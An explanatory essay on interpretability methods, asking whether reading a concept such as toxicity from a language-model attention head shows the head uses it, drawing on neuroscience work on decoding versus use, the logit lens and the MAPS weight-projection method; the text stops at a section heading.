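# Does being able to read a concept from a model component show that the component uses it?

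## Attention heads, and what it means to use a concept

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. Researchers study what each component of a trained model contributes. In a large language model, one of the most studied components is the attention head, a small unit that moves information from earlier words in a text to later ones. A model has hundreds or thousands of heads. They take shape during training and aren't designed individually, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one does.

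One common method is to translate a head's output into words. The output is a list of numbers, which simple arithmetic converts into a score for every word the model knows, and the researcher looks at the highest-scoring words. A head whose top words are insults and threats might be called a "toxic head" and assumed to produce the model's abusive language. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, ranked heads by how common toxic words were in such translations and then altered the model at the highest-ranked heads. *Head Pursuit* (2025) also used toxic keywords to help choose heads. The same reasoning applies to any subject, and to a head's weights as well as its output. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) covers methods that use the weights to score how strongly a head promotes one word in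 response to another.

Pettyjohn and colleagues caution that these translations are observational and do not by themselves establish a causal mechanism. Understanding why requires knowing where a head's output goes.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of *d* numbers, where *d* ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in the largest. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it, but the stream itself does no processing.

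In each layer, several attention heads work in parallel, each adding a vector to the stream, and then a feed-forward block adds another. Researchers say that a component "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by a matrix of learned weights, and "writes" to it when it adds a vector.

Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. At position *i*, the output of head *h* is

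o_h = ( Σ_j a_ij x_j ) W_V W_O

x_j is the residual stream at position *j*, and the sum runs over the current position and all earlier ones. The attention weight a_ij is the share of the head's attention that goes from position *i* to position *j*. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so the bracket is a weighted average of the residual streams the head attends to. The value matrix W_V compresses that average to a much shorter vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers, and the output matrix W_O expands it back to *d* numbers so the result can be added to the residual stream. The query and key matrices set the attention weights by comparing the current position with each position in the sum.

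Elhage and colleagues stress that a head's query and key matrices, which determine where it attends, are separable from the product W_V W_O, which determines what it writes once it attends there. That product stays the same on every prompt, but the attention weights and the streams change. For example, a head that copies whatever it attends to might attend to "idiot" on the prompt "He called me an idiot, and I said", and write a vector that translates into "idiot", "fool" and "moron". On "He handed me a parcel, and I said", the same head would write "parcel". A researcher who had looked only at prompts about quarrels would have mistaken it for a head specific to toxic language.

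The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector it adds to the stream. Because of the non-linear step, the block's response to a head's output depends on what else is in the stream.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the final residual stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Since every component only adds to the stream, its final value is a sum:

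x_final = x_0 + (all head outputs) + (all feed-forward outputs)

where x_0 is the starting vector. Multiplying by W_U distributes over this sum, and so Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the logits as a sum of separate contributions, with a term o_h W_U for each head. Transformers also rescale the stream before each reading, a step called layer normalisation, so the split is exact only if one treats the scaling factor as fixed.

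When a researcher translates a head's output into words and finds insults, they are reading the term o_h W_U. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that the additive structure makes such translations possible. That structure also gives the "toxic head" inference some support, because a term that favours "idiot" does, taken alone, raise that word's score. But it is one term among many. Suppose the head adds 2 to the logit of "idiot", the other terms add up to −5, and "friend" has a final logit of 4. The final logit of "idiot" is then −3, and the model is about 1,100 times as likely to write "friend" as "idiot".

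The terms also depend on one another. An early-layer head changes the input to every later component that reads from that position, so it can change other terms in the sum as well as adding its own.

### Four statements about a head

Someone who calls a head toxic could mean any of these:

- An observer can tell from the head's output whether the text contains an insult.
- The head writes this information in a form that later parts of the model could read.
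- Later parts do read it, and the model's tendency to write insults depends on it.
- Producing insults is what the head does.

Each statement can be true while the one below it is false.

A concept is *decodable*, or readable, from a component when an observer can recover it from the component's activity better than chance. Information of this kind is common in nature. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age. A forester can learn the age by counting the rings, but the tree doesn't use that information.

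The philosopher Jacqueline Harding gives decodability a mathematical form. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, starts from the mutual information between a property Z and a component's activity h over a range of inputs:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before observing the activity, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Researchers estimate the difference by training a probe, a classifier that predicts the property from the activity. The probe's expected loss cannot be lower than H(Z | h), so H(Z) minus that loss is a lower bound on the information the activity carries about the property. If half of the prompts contain an insult, H(Z) is one bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activity carries at least 0.8 bits. This calculation does not involve the rest of the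 model, so the figure would be the same if every later layer were deleted.

A probe can succeed even if the component doesn't encode the concept, because the probe may have picked up something that correlates with it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. Similarly, a probe for insults might respond to capital letters and exclamation marks.

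Whether later parts *could* read the concept depends on how it is represented. Every later component begins by multiplying the stream by a matrix, so it can easily read information that lies along a single direction, while information that takes an elaborate classifier to extract may be harder to read this way. Harding therefore suggests that a probe should count as a plausible stand-in for the rest of the model only if it is linear and no larger than necessary, though she treats both conditions as open to revision.

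Whether a later head can read what an earlier head writes also depends on direction. A head with a 128-number bottleneck in a stream of 4,096 numbers can write to only about 3 per cent of the available dimensions, and other heads read from similarly small portions. Elhage and colleagues point out that two heads can therefore easily fail to interact at all. If the product of the earlier head's output matrix and the later head's value matrix is zero, the value matrix picks up nothing the earlier head wrote. A nonzero product shows only that information can pass along that route, and perhaps nothing uses the concept.

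A model *uses* a concept at a component when later parts of the model depend on that information in normal operation, so that changing it there changes the behaviour in question. Similarly, when a thermometer controls a boiler, the heating depends on the reading, so warming the sensor by hand will switch the boiler off.

Harding also defines use counterfactually. A system uses the information that some activity carries about a property if reducing that information, while leaving the activity otherwise unchanged, would make the system do worse at its task. For the toxic head, researchers would measure how often the model writes insults. Both parts of the condition are hard to meet. Researchers do not know how the later layers decode the information, so they cannot be sure they have reduced what those layers can decode. The same vector also carries information about many other properties, which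 an edit can easily disturb.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, illustrate the difference with refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request. If activity at some layer predicts whether the model will refuse, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes it. An earlier layer could hold some other concept that influences both the activity and the refusal. If changing the activity also changes the refusals, the researcher may make the stronger claim that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. According to Joshi and colleagues, the researcher still may not conclude that they have found *the* refusal mechanism.

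### Why function is more than use

That last conclusion would be a *functional claim*, a statement about what a component does or is for. This is stronger than a claim about use, because a component can affect a behaviour without specialising in it. For example, the heating depends on the temperature sensor, but the sensor's function is to measure temperature, and the ventilation and the fire alarm may depend on it too.

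A language model's insults can depend in many ways on heads that aren't specific to insults. If a head supports ordinary English grammar, removing it might turn the model's text into gibberish, which would reduce insults along with every other kind of coherent text. Another head might register hostility in the user's message, and the model might use that information both when it returns an insult and when it tries to calm the user down. "Toxic head" would be a poor name for this second head, even if its output translates into insults and the model's insults depend on it.

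*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) raises the related problem that one head can serve several functions in different contexts. Removing the head disturbs all of them, so this shows that the head is important but not what it does. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, interprets removal experiments the same way and also asks whether moving a head's activity into a different prompt would carry the supposed computation with it.

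A single head may even be the wrong unit of analysis. Later components receive only the sum of what the heads in a layer write, so training can divide one contribution among several heads in many different ways. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* makes this point for a setting in which the researchers know the target computation exactly. The task determines the heads' joint contribution but not each head's share.

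Functional claims about heads can still be tested. The survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts heads by function, and some of the field's labels are quite specific. An "induction head", for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it, an operation researchers can check on any text. "Toxic head", by contrast, describes only the subject matter of a word list. To make it a testable claim, a researcher would have to state the operation the head supposedly performs and derive from it what should change and what should stay the same when the head is disturbed, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. For example, disturbing a head that specialises in producing insults should affect insults much more than grammar or factual recall.

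### Used for which behaviour, on which inputs

"Used" always means "used for some behaviour on some inputs". Information about insults at a certain head might matter when the model continues an online quarrel but not when it counts the words in that quarrel. Harding builds this into her definition by tying every claim to a task, which she treats as a set of inputs and a measure of output quality.

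*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that writing the task into the criteria makes claims about representation less general, so they explain less. That is a real drawback, but for a claim about a single head, the narrower statement is usually all that the evidence supports, and a researcher who wants a broader one can test more tasks. Negative results are also limited to the tasks tested, so a head that has no effect on the model's replies to polite letters may still affect what it writes in a quarrel.

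## Why neuroscientists separate decoding from use

Neuroscientists had to distinguish decodable information from used information before interpretability researchers did. In the early 2000s they began training classifiers to identify what a person was seeing from a brain scan, and many took a classifier's success as evidence of what the scanned region represents. Critics of this inference made several of the arguments that now apply to attention heads, and other researchers silenced brain areas in monkeys to find out which ones the animals' decisions depended on.

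### How to decode a brain scan

The usual method is multivariate pattern analysis, or MVPA. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, illustrate it with a simple experiment. A person in an fMRI scanner views two striped patterns, tilted at different angles, over many trials. The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which rise and fall with neural activity. The analysis then has four steps:

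1. Record the activity. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and produces a number for each voxel on each trial.
2. Choose a region. The example uses part of V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input. If the region has 200 voxels, each trial gives a list of 200 numbers.
3. Train a classifier on some of the trials. It is usually linear, which means that it multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and chooses one of the two patterns if the total exceeds a threshold. Training sets the weights.
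4. Test the classifier on the remaining trials. Researchers repeat the process with different trials held back each time, and average the accuracy. If the average is reliably better than chance, the tilt of the stripes is decodable from the region.

Training a probe on a language model follows the same procedure as MVPA. Older analyses of brain scans averaged the activity across a region, so they missed any difference between two patterns with the same average. MVPA can detect these differences. In 2001, Haxby and colleagues used it to find information about faces in visual cortex outside the fusiform face area, which earlier studies had treated as a specialised module for faces.

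### The decoder's dictum

Many researchers reasoned that if they could decode information from a pattern of activity, they had strong evidence that the pattern represented it. Ritchie and colleagues call this inference the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false. On their definition, a representation must carry information and play a role in the system because of that information. Researchers who follow the dictum are therefore treating the fact that information can be decoded as strong evidence that the system uses it.

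There is a reasonable argument for taking that step. If the brain stores information in patterns of activity, some other part of the brain must be able to decode those patterns. Many models of neural coding assume that it does so by taking weighted sums over many neurons, as a linear classifier does. It seems to follow that the brain could extract whatever a linear classifier can. Researchers who reason this way reject the same inference for non-linear classifiers, because these are powerful enough to extract information that the brain could not. Harding similarly argues that probes should fit the architecture of the later parts of the model and be no more complex than their accuracy requires.

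Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" too. Training adjusts the weights to exploit any difference between the two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. V1 is a good test case because neuroscientists know that its neurons encode the orientation of lines. Neurons with similar preferences sit together in columns, but in humans these are only about 2 millimetres in scale, smaller than a typical voxel. A voxel should therefore contain a mixture of preferences and respond about equally to every orientation. Classifiers decode orientation from V1 anyway, and researchers disagree about why. Voxels may happen to sample the columns unevenly, V1's map of the visual field may have a larger-scale bias, or the classifier may rely on responses to the edges of the stimulus. So even where a region does represent the decoded property, the classifier may succeed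 for an unrelated reason.

Trusting only the regions where decoding works best does not save the dictum, because accuracy can be higher in a less specialised region. Seymour and colleagues decoded the direction of visual motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1 but only 65 per cent from V5/MT+, the area that specialises in motion. Most cells in MT+ encode direction, while fewer than half of V1 neurons are sensitive to motion at all. Decodable information can also be too widespread to single out any region. The philosopher Weiskopf, in *What Decoding Can't Do*, mentions a study that decoded the processing of rewards from 30 per cent of all voxels, spread over nearly every major division of the brain.

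Failure to decode information is no more reliable as evidence that the information is absent. Dubois and colleagues could not decode the identity of a face from fMRI activity in a region of the macaque brain where recordings from single neurons showed that identity was strongly represented. Presumably the neurons for different faces were so evenly mixed that each voxel responded similarly to all of them. A probe may likewise miss a concept that a language model represents because the researcher chose the wrong type of classifier or the wrong inputs.

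### Who receives the signal?

de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, trace the mistake to a missing part of information theory. Claude Shannon, who founded that theory, described communication as a transmitter sending a signal over a channel to a receiver. A physical signal counts as information only relative to a receiver that can decode it. According to de-Wit and colleagues, most neuroimaging studies implicitly treat the experimenter as the receiver, when neuroscience needs to know what the rest of the brain can receive. They call these perspectives "experimenter-as-receiver" and "cortex-as-receiver".

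Their example is a temperature gauge that sends electric current to a heater. One heater might run whenever there is current in the wire. Another might switch between on and off each time a pulse arrives, and a third might respond only to the timing of the pulses. An engineer who measures the current learns the same thing in all three cases, but cannot tell from it what the heater will do. Similarly, a neuron might fire rapidly whenever a certain object appears, while other brain areas respond only to the timing of its spikes or to a combination of many neurons. An experimenter could then tell from the neuron's firing rate that the object had appeared, even though the brain does not use that rate.

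In multivoxel pattern analysis (MVPA), a classifier often combines voxels from all of V1, but each neuron in V2, the next visual area, takes input from only a small part of V1. There may be no neuron in V2 that could compute the classifier's sum.

Maps in the primary visual cortex (V1) raise the same issue. Neighbouring points on the retina send signals to neighbouring neurons in V1, so an experimenter can tell where an object is by looking at which patch of V1 is active. But a neuron elsewhere in the brain has no obvious way to detect how close together two V1 neurons are. The map may serve only to keep the wiring efficient. DF, a patient with brain damage, has a V1 map that researchers can reconstruct with a scanner, yet she is severely impaired at judging where objects are in relation to each other.

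Sometimes a decoded signal only needs to inform the experimenter. A doctor who uses a scan to find out whether an unresponsive patient is conscious needs a reliable sign of consciousness, and it doesn't matter whether the rest of the brain uses the same signal. Weiskopf similarly distinguishes predictive inferences, which treat brain activity as an indicator of a mental process, from functional ones, which treat it as the mechanism. He argues that many decoding studies make functional claims on evidence that supports only predictive ones. In a language model, a head could likewise be useful in a monitor that warns of insults even if it plays no part in producing them.

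### The retina and the copied command

A system can carry information before or after the relevant processing without using it in the way the decoder suggests. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* (Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of each.

The retina carries all the visual information that the brain receives from the eye. With a powerful enough decoder, a researcher could probably tell from retinal activity whether a person is looking at a cat or a dog. That wouldn't mean that the retina recognises animals, because later brain areas turn the raw signal into a category.

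Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, explain the mathematics behind this example. Suppose a property Z of the input affects a first stage of processing h_1, which is the only source of information for a second stage h_2. The data processing inequality then guarantees that

I(Z; h_2) ≤ I(Z; h_1)

where I is the mutual information defined earlier. Processing can make information easier to extract but cannot add any. Therefore anything decodable from a late stage is also decodable from every earlier one, if the decoder is unrestricted, and a successful decoder cannot show which stage did the work.

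In a transformer, the inequality applies to the residual streams at all positions together, because each layer computes its output from the streams it receives. It does not apply to a single attention head, since information can bypass the head by staying in the stream. Decoding a concept from a head is a little more informative than decoding it from a whole layer, because the head must at least have taken that information from the stream.

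Glaser and colleagues' other example concerns movement. When motor cortex sends a command to the muscles, a copy can also reach somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and the position of the body. A researcher could then predict a movement from somatosensory activity before the movement begins. That timing doesn't show that somatosensory cortex generates the movement, because the command came from motor cortex. In a language model, a late head could likewise pick up information about an insult that earlier components have already made the most likely next word.

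### Linking patterns to behaviour

If a brain area contributes to a judgement, its activity should differ when the judgement is wrong. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher tested this in 2007 with people who sorted objects into three shape categories in an fMRI scanner. The researchers could decode the category from several visual areas, including early retinotopic cortex, which preserves the layout of the retina, and the later lateral occipital cortex (LOC). In LOC, the category was decodable only when the participant answered correctly. In retinotopic cortex, decoding did not differ between correct and incorrect trials. de-Wit and colleagues add that when a participant made a mistake, the LOC decoder often made the same one.

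This is better evidence of use than decoding accuracy alone, because it distinguishes between two areas that both carry the information. But it does not show that early visual cortex is unused, since visual signals pass through the early areas on their way to LOC. As de-Wit and colleagues point out, V1 has no direct connection to the areas likely to make the final decision. V1's contribution could therefore be essential and still correlate poorly with the answer.

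A positive correlation can also be misleading. Ritchie and colleagues note that activity in V1 has predicted whether people were experiencing a visual illusion, although V1 mainly encodes simple features such as brightness and orientation. An area may carry information that correlates with what the brain uses, but in a format the brain cannot read out for the task.

They therefore propose a stricter rule. Decoding supports a claim about representation when the structure of the activity predicts behaviour through a plausible psychological model of how people use the information. One such model concerns reaction times. In signal detection theory, a standard account of how people make uncertain judgements, a person compares the evidence with a boundary between two answers. A natural extension is that people decide faster when the evidence is further from the boundary. Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues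 trained classifiers to sort objects into categories using brain activity, and found that people responded faster to objects whose activity lay further from the classifier's boundary. Sha and colleagues instead asked people to rate how alike various animals and objects were, then looked for brain areas in which similar items produced similar patterns. The best matches reflected a gradual scale from inanimate to animate, with no sharp division.

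In both cases, the behavioural data test the classifier on something it wasn't trained to predict. Ritchie and colleagues rightly do not claim that these results settle what the areas represent, because a clear photograph might move activity away from the boundary in one area and speed up the response through another. The equivalent test for a toxic head would be to use how strongly it responds to each prompt to predict how likely the model is to write an insult. The result would be worth knowing, but an openly abusive prompt could increase both the head's response and the chance of an insult by separate routes. To rule this out, researchers have to intervene.

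### Silencing areas of the monkey brain

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, compared two areas of the macaque brain during decisions about motion. The monkeys watched a moving stimulus, judged its overall direction, and reported it by looking at one of two targets. The middle temporal area (MT) encodes visual motion. In the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), activity rises or falls gradually during the trial, at a rate that depends on the strength of the motion, as one would expect if LIP accumulated evidence until the animal decided.

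The researchers first measured how well each neuron's activity predicted the monkey's choice when the stimulus gave no clue. On this measure, called choice probability, 0.5 means the activity predicts the choice no better than chance, and 1 means it predicts the choice perfectly. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, so LIP activity was a much better guide to what the monkey had decided.

Katz and colleagues then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, and confirmed with electrodes that the neurons had stopped firing. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5 per cent. Performance recovered when the researchers moved the stimulus to a part of the visual field that the silenced neurons did not cover, so drowsiness did not explain the loss. Silencing LIP in 21 sessions reduced sensitivity by 3.7 per cent, which was not statistically distinguishable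 from zero, and did not bias the monkeys' choices in either direction.

A researcher who ranked the two areas by how well they predicted the decision would have silenced the wrong one. A researcher who ranks attention heads by the number of insults in their word lists could make the same mistake.

Silencing LIP with the drug did change behaviour in a separate task, where the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets. Silencing it on one side of the brain reduced choices of the target on the opposite side of space by about 9 per cent and made eye movements to that side less accurate. The monkeys therefore used LIP for some behaviour, though apparently not for judging motion.

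#### The case for compensation

Other areas could have taken over when LIP was silenced. Katz and colleagues acknowledged this and looked for signs of it, such as an impairment that faded during a session, but found none. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues, 2022) did report such signs. This team silenced a volume of cortex about 1.5 times as large as Katz and colleagues had, and tracked the monkeys' choices from the first trial on. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

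In the first 100 trials after the first inactivation, all four monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area less often than before. Across the sessions with a clear initial bias, they were correct about 60 per cent of the time when the evidence favoured that side and 80 to 100 per cent of the time when it favoured the other. The gap shrank over a few hundred trials and had almost disappeared by trial 500, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the initial bias also weakened from one session to the next. Pooling trials over long sessions could easily hide an effect like this.

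Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) had already reported a similar pattern in MT, in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*. Suppressing neurons there with light changed the monkeys' judgements of direction and their confidence in those judgements, but only temporarily. There is little doubt that monkeys use MT to judge motion, so the result fits the lesson Jeurissen and colleagues draw, that "causation does not imply necessity." If the effect of suppressing MT can fade, a missing effect in LIP is weak evidence that the brain does not use LIP.

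Neuroscientists also warn that an area may not itself produce a behaviour even if silencing the area impairs it, because the silencing can disturb distant regions that depend on that area.

In both LIP studies, silencing LIP on one side made monkeys avoid targets on the opposite side. The studies differ on whether this bias extends to judgements about evidence. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that Katz and colleagues silenced too few of the relevant neurons and used a stimulus so conspicuous that the monkeys had little need to accumulate evidence. The later results make it likely that LIP contributes to such decisions, but they do not establish that it accumulates the evidence, because the effects on sensitivity were inconsistent and a bias towards one side could have other causes. LIP's role may also depend on the task. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions*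 summarises experiments in which monkeys categorised motion stimuli and responded with their hands. Inactivating LIP in these experiments indicated that it helps to evaluate the stimulus.

A claim about function is easier to test when it predicts a specific pattern of impairment. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* tests the idea that the superior colliculus, which exchanges signals with LIP, helps to end deliberation once the animal has enough evidence. If it does, inactivating it should raise the amount of evidence the animal requires, and so delay difficult decisions the most. If inactivation only slowed eye movements, it would delay all decisions about equally. The delay grew as the motion became harder to judge, and for the weakest motion it was about five times the delay in a simple eye-movement task.

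#### Signals that outlast the neurons' output

All of these experiments infer use from changes in behaviour. Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, instead tested which signals remain in an area when its neurons can no longer send output. They recorded from MT in two monkeys and from V4, another visual area, in two more. Their electrodes picked up both the spikes that neurons fire and local field potentials, which are slower electrical signals that partly reflect the input arriving at an area. Muscimol stopped the spikes but not the field potentials.

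Before the injection, field potentials in two frequency bands predicted the monkeys' choices slightly better than chance. After the injection silenced the neurons, choice probability in the higher band (70 to 150 hertz) fell from 0.521 to 0.501. In the lower band (30 to 70 hertz), it hardly changed, from 0.526 to 0.521. The lower-band signal cannot have depended on the local neurons' output, since there was none. It probably reached the area from elsewhere, like the copied motor command. The higher-band signal did depend on that output, as one would expect if it was part of the area's contribution to the decision.

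Hou and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify the stimulus from the higher band. In V4, its accuracy was 62.6 per cent before the injection and 61.6 per cent after, so an observer could still decode the stimulus from V4 after it had stopped transmitting anything to the rest of the brain. In MT, accuracy was 56.6 per cent before and 51.9 per cent after, too close to chance to show much.

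### From brains to language models

Ivanova and colleagues brought this debate to researchers who train probes on artificial networks. They argue that the design of a probe should depend on what the researcher wants to know. A researcher can use any classifier to test whether a property is predictable from a layer's activity, but needs one that resembles what later layers do to test whether those layers could easily use the property. Neuroscientists usually choose a linear classifier for the second test, but Ivanova and colleagues warn that most transformations between the layers of a language model are non-linear, so a linear probe may underestimate what the model can use.

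They also recommend using an *encoder*, which reverses the decoder's task. It predicts the activity from the property, and so measures how much of the activity the property explains. Suppose a probe can detect insults from a head's output with high accuracy, but the presence of insults explains only 2 per cent of the variation in that output. The head's activity must then depend mostly on something else, and "toxic head" would be a misleading label.

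Harding's framework combines these concerns into three criteria for saying that a component represents a property. Two are information and use, defined as described earlier. The third is that the component's activity must be able to *misrepresent* the property.

Since researchers do not know how the model decodes the information, Harding tests for use with a whole set of plausible probes. Let h be the activity on some input, a(h) the activity after an edit, and g a probe that assigns a probability to each possible label. The edit removes information about the property only if

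H( g(a(h)) ) > H( g(h) )

for every successful probe g in the set, where H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the probe's answer. If a probe is 95 per cent sure that a text contains an insult, the entropy is 0.29 bits. If the edit reduces its confidence to 60 per cent, the entropy rises to 0.97 bits. When every plausible probe becomes less certain and the model also performs worse, there is evidence that the model was using the information, provided that the edit left everything else alone. Which probes belong in the set is an open problem, and if it omits the one that resembles the model's own method, the edit may leave the important information intact.

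The possibility of misrepresentation matters because researchers often want to explain a model's mistakes. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone attributes the error to BERT representing "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation assumes that activity inside BERT can indicate a verb when the word is a noun. To test it, researchers could change the activity to indicate a noun and check whether BERT then classifies the sentence as grammatical. For a toxic head, they could find friendly teasing that the head's activity marks as abuse and check whether the model responds as it would to an insult. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher's finding follows the same logic, since the errors in LOC matched the participants' errors.

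Not everyone thinks this third criterion is necessary. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) adopts criteria similar to Harding's information and use criteria but treats misrepresentation as redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* also leaves it out, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. Mistakes are still useful evidence even if misrepresentation isn't part of the definition, because they are cases where what the component indicates differs from what is in the text.

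### Where the comparison with brains fails

Language model researchers have large advantages over neuroscientists. An fMRI scan measures blood oxygen, which neurons do not use to communicate, so a decoder can succeed because of how voxels happen to sample the cortex. In a language model, the numbers researchers record from the residual stream are the same ones that later layers receive. Researchers also know every component that reads from the stream and the exact weights it uses, whereas de-Wit and colleagues could only argue from anatomy about what V2 might receive from V1.

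Interventions on language models are also far more precise. Muscimol spreads through a few millimetres of tissue and silences everything there. In a language model, a researcher can replace the output of one attention head at one position and run the same prompt again. The weights do not change between runs, so the model cannot gradually learn to do without the head, as the monkeys seem to have learned to do without LIP. Later components can still compensate for the change within a single run.

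These advantages do not remove the original problem. Harding observes that researchers already have a complete low-level account of how later layers respond to any activity, but still learn very little from it about how the model handles higher-level properties such as grammatical roles or insults. Even an exact intervention may not show where the processing happens. Ivanova and colleagues give the example of removing part-of-speech information from an early layer, which would hurt the model's performance even if the components that process parts of speech were several layers later.

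## What projecting a head onto the vocabulary measures

A language model applies its unembedding matrix only to the final residual stream, but researchers can multiply other vectors by it too. In 2020 an anonymous blogger tried this on GPT-2's earlier residual stream and found that the middle layers often produced sensible predictions of the next word. The technique became known as the logit lens. Researchers have since applied it to single attention heads, and they base labels such as "toxic head" on the resulting word lists.

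### From a head's output to a list of words

The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the head's output at one position.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding. This takes the dot product of the head's output with a vector that the unembedding holds for each token.
4. Rank the tokens by score and look at the top of the list.

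Imagine a toy model with a residual stream of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens. A head writes (3, 1). Leaving out the normalisation for now, the scores are:

| Token | Token's vector | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | (1, 0) | 3 | 0.88 |
| please | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.12 |
| table | (−1, 1) | −2 | 0.01 |

Applying the softmax to the scores gives the probabilities the model would predict if the final residual stream contained only this head's output, which never happens in practice. The differences between scores are more informative. The head raises the score of "idiot" by 2 relative to that of "please", so if nothing else changes, it multiplies the odds of "idiot" against "please" by e², or about 7.4.

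If the head's output were a hundred times smaller, at (0.03, 0.01), the scores would be 0.03, 0.01 and −0.02, and the ranking would be the same. But the head would add only 0.03 to the top logit and change the odds of "idiot" against "please" by about 2 per cent. A researcher who looked only at the ranked words could not distinguish this head from the original.

Normalisation can hide the size even from someone who looks at the scores. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes a common form of it as

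N(z) = Γz / r(z)

where r(z) is the root mean square of the numbers in z, and Γ multiplies each number by a learned constant. If the constants are all 1, the output (3, 1) has a scale of about 2.24 and becomes (1.34, 0.45). The output (0.03, 0.01) has a scale a hundred times smaller, so it also becomes (1.34, 0.45). To measure what a head really adds to the logits, a researcher has to divide by the scale of the complete final stream instead. If that scale is 10, the larger output adds 0.3 to the logit of "idiot" and the smaller one adds 0.003. Published versions differ on this step. Zhang and colleagues leave normalisation out of their formula, while Pettyjohn and colleagues apply the model's own.

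The top of the list can also hide what a head suppresses. If the toy head writes (−3, −1), the highest-scoring token is "table", although the head's largest effect is to make "idiot" less likely. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* found that 20 to 36 per cent of the heads it could classify in real models suppress at least one type of word.

### The case for the model's own output matrix

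The logit lens has an advantage over a probe because it uses the unembedding, which is part of the model. A probe may pick up information that no part of the model reads, but the unembedding reads the sum that every head adds to, so the model uses the path from the head to the output on every prompt. In the terms de-Wit and colleagues applied to the brain, the unembedding is a receiver inside the system, unlike the experimenter.

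The Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, says that each probe needs labels chosen in advance, so its results may not reflect how the model performs the task it was trained for. The logit lens scores the whole vocabulary and can reveal a concept that nobody was looking for. It also needs no labelled data or training.

The argument is strongest for heads near the end of the model. After a head in the last layer writes to the stream, only the final feed-forward block can use its output before the unembedding. A large score for "idiot" from such a head is good evidence that the head directly makes the word more likely on that prompt.

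### Projecting the weights

To avoid mistaking a copying head for a specialist, researchers can project the head's weights, which are the same on every prompt. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* does this with a method called MAPS, which computes

M = E W_V W_O W_U

where E is the embedding matrix, which holds each token's starting vector. Each entry of M is a score for a pair of tokens, and measures how strongly the head promotes the second token when it attends to the first. In most of the models, MAPS also passes the starting vectors through the first feed-forward block, because later heads never receive them in their raw form.

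With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, M has 2.5 billion entries, so a researcher has to choose which ones to look at. MAPS can start from a relation, such as country to capital. The head's score for the relation is the share of known pairs, such as France and Paris, in which the second token is among the *k* tokens the head promotes most in response to the first. For most relations *k* is 10, or 25 in the Llama 3.1 models, which have larger vocabularies. If the right capital is among the top *k* tokens for 8 of 40 countries, the head's score is 20 per cent. MAPS counts a head as implementing a relation when the score reaches 15 per cent.

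A label such as "maps countries to their capitals" names an operation, so it is easier to test than "toxic head".

MAPS can also work without a list of relations. It finds the tokens whose vectors the head enlarges most, collects the words the head promotes in response to them, and uses GPT-4o, a language model, to describe any pattern. GPT-4o found patterns in 62 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. One head mapped periods of time to longer ones, such as day to month and month to year. GPT-4o agreed with human judges about whether there was a pattern in 80 per cent of cases. However, the choice of starting tokens strongly affects which pairs are examined. In GPT-2 XL, the pairs chosen this way had almost no overlap with those that have the largest entries in M.

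### How MAPS checked its labels

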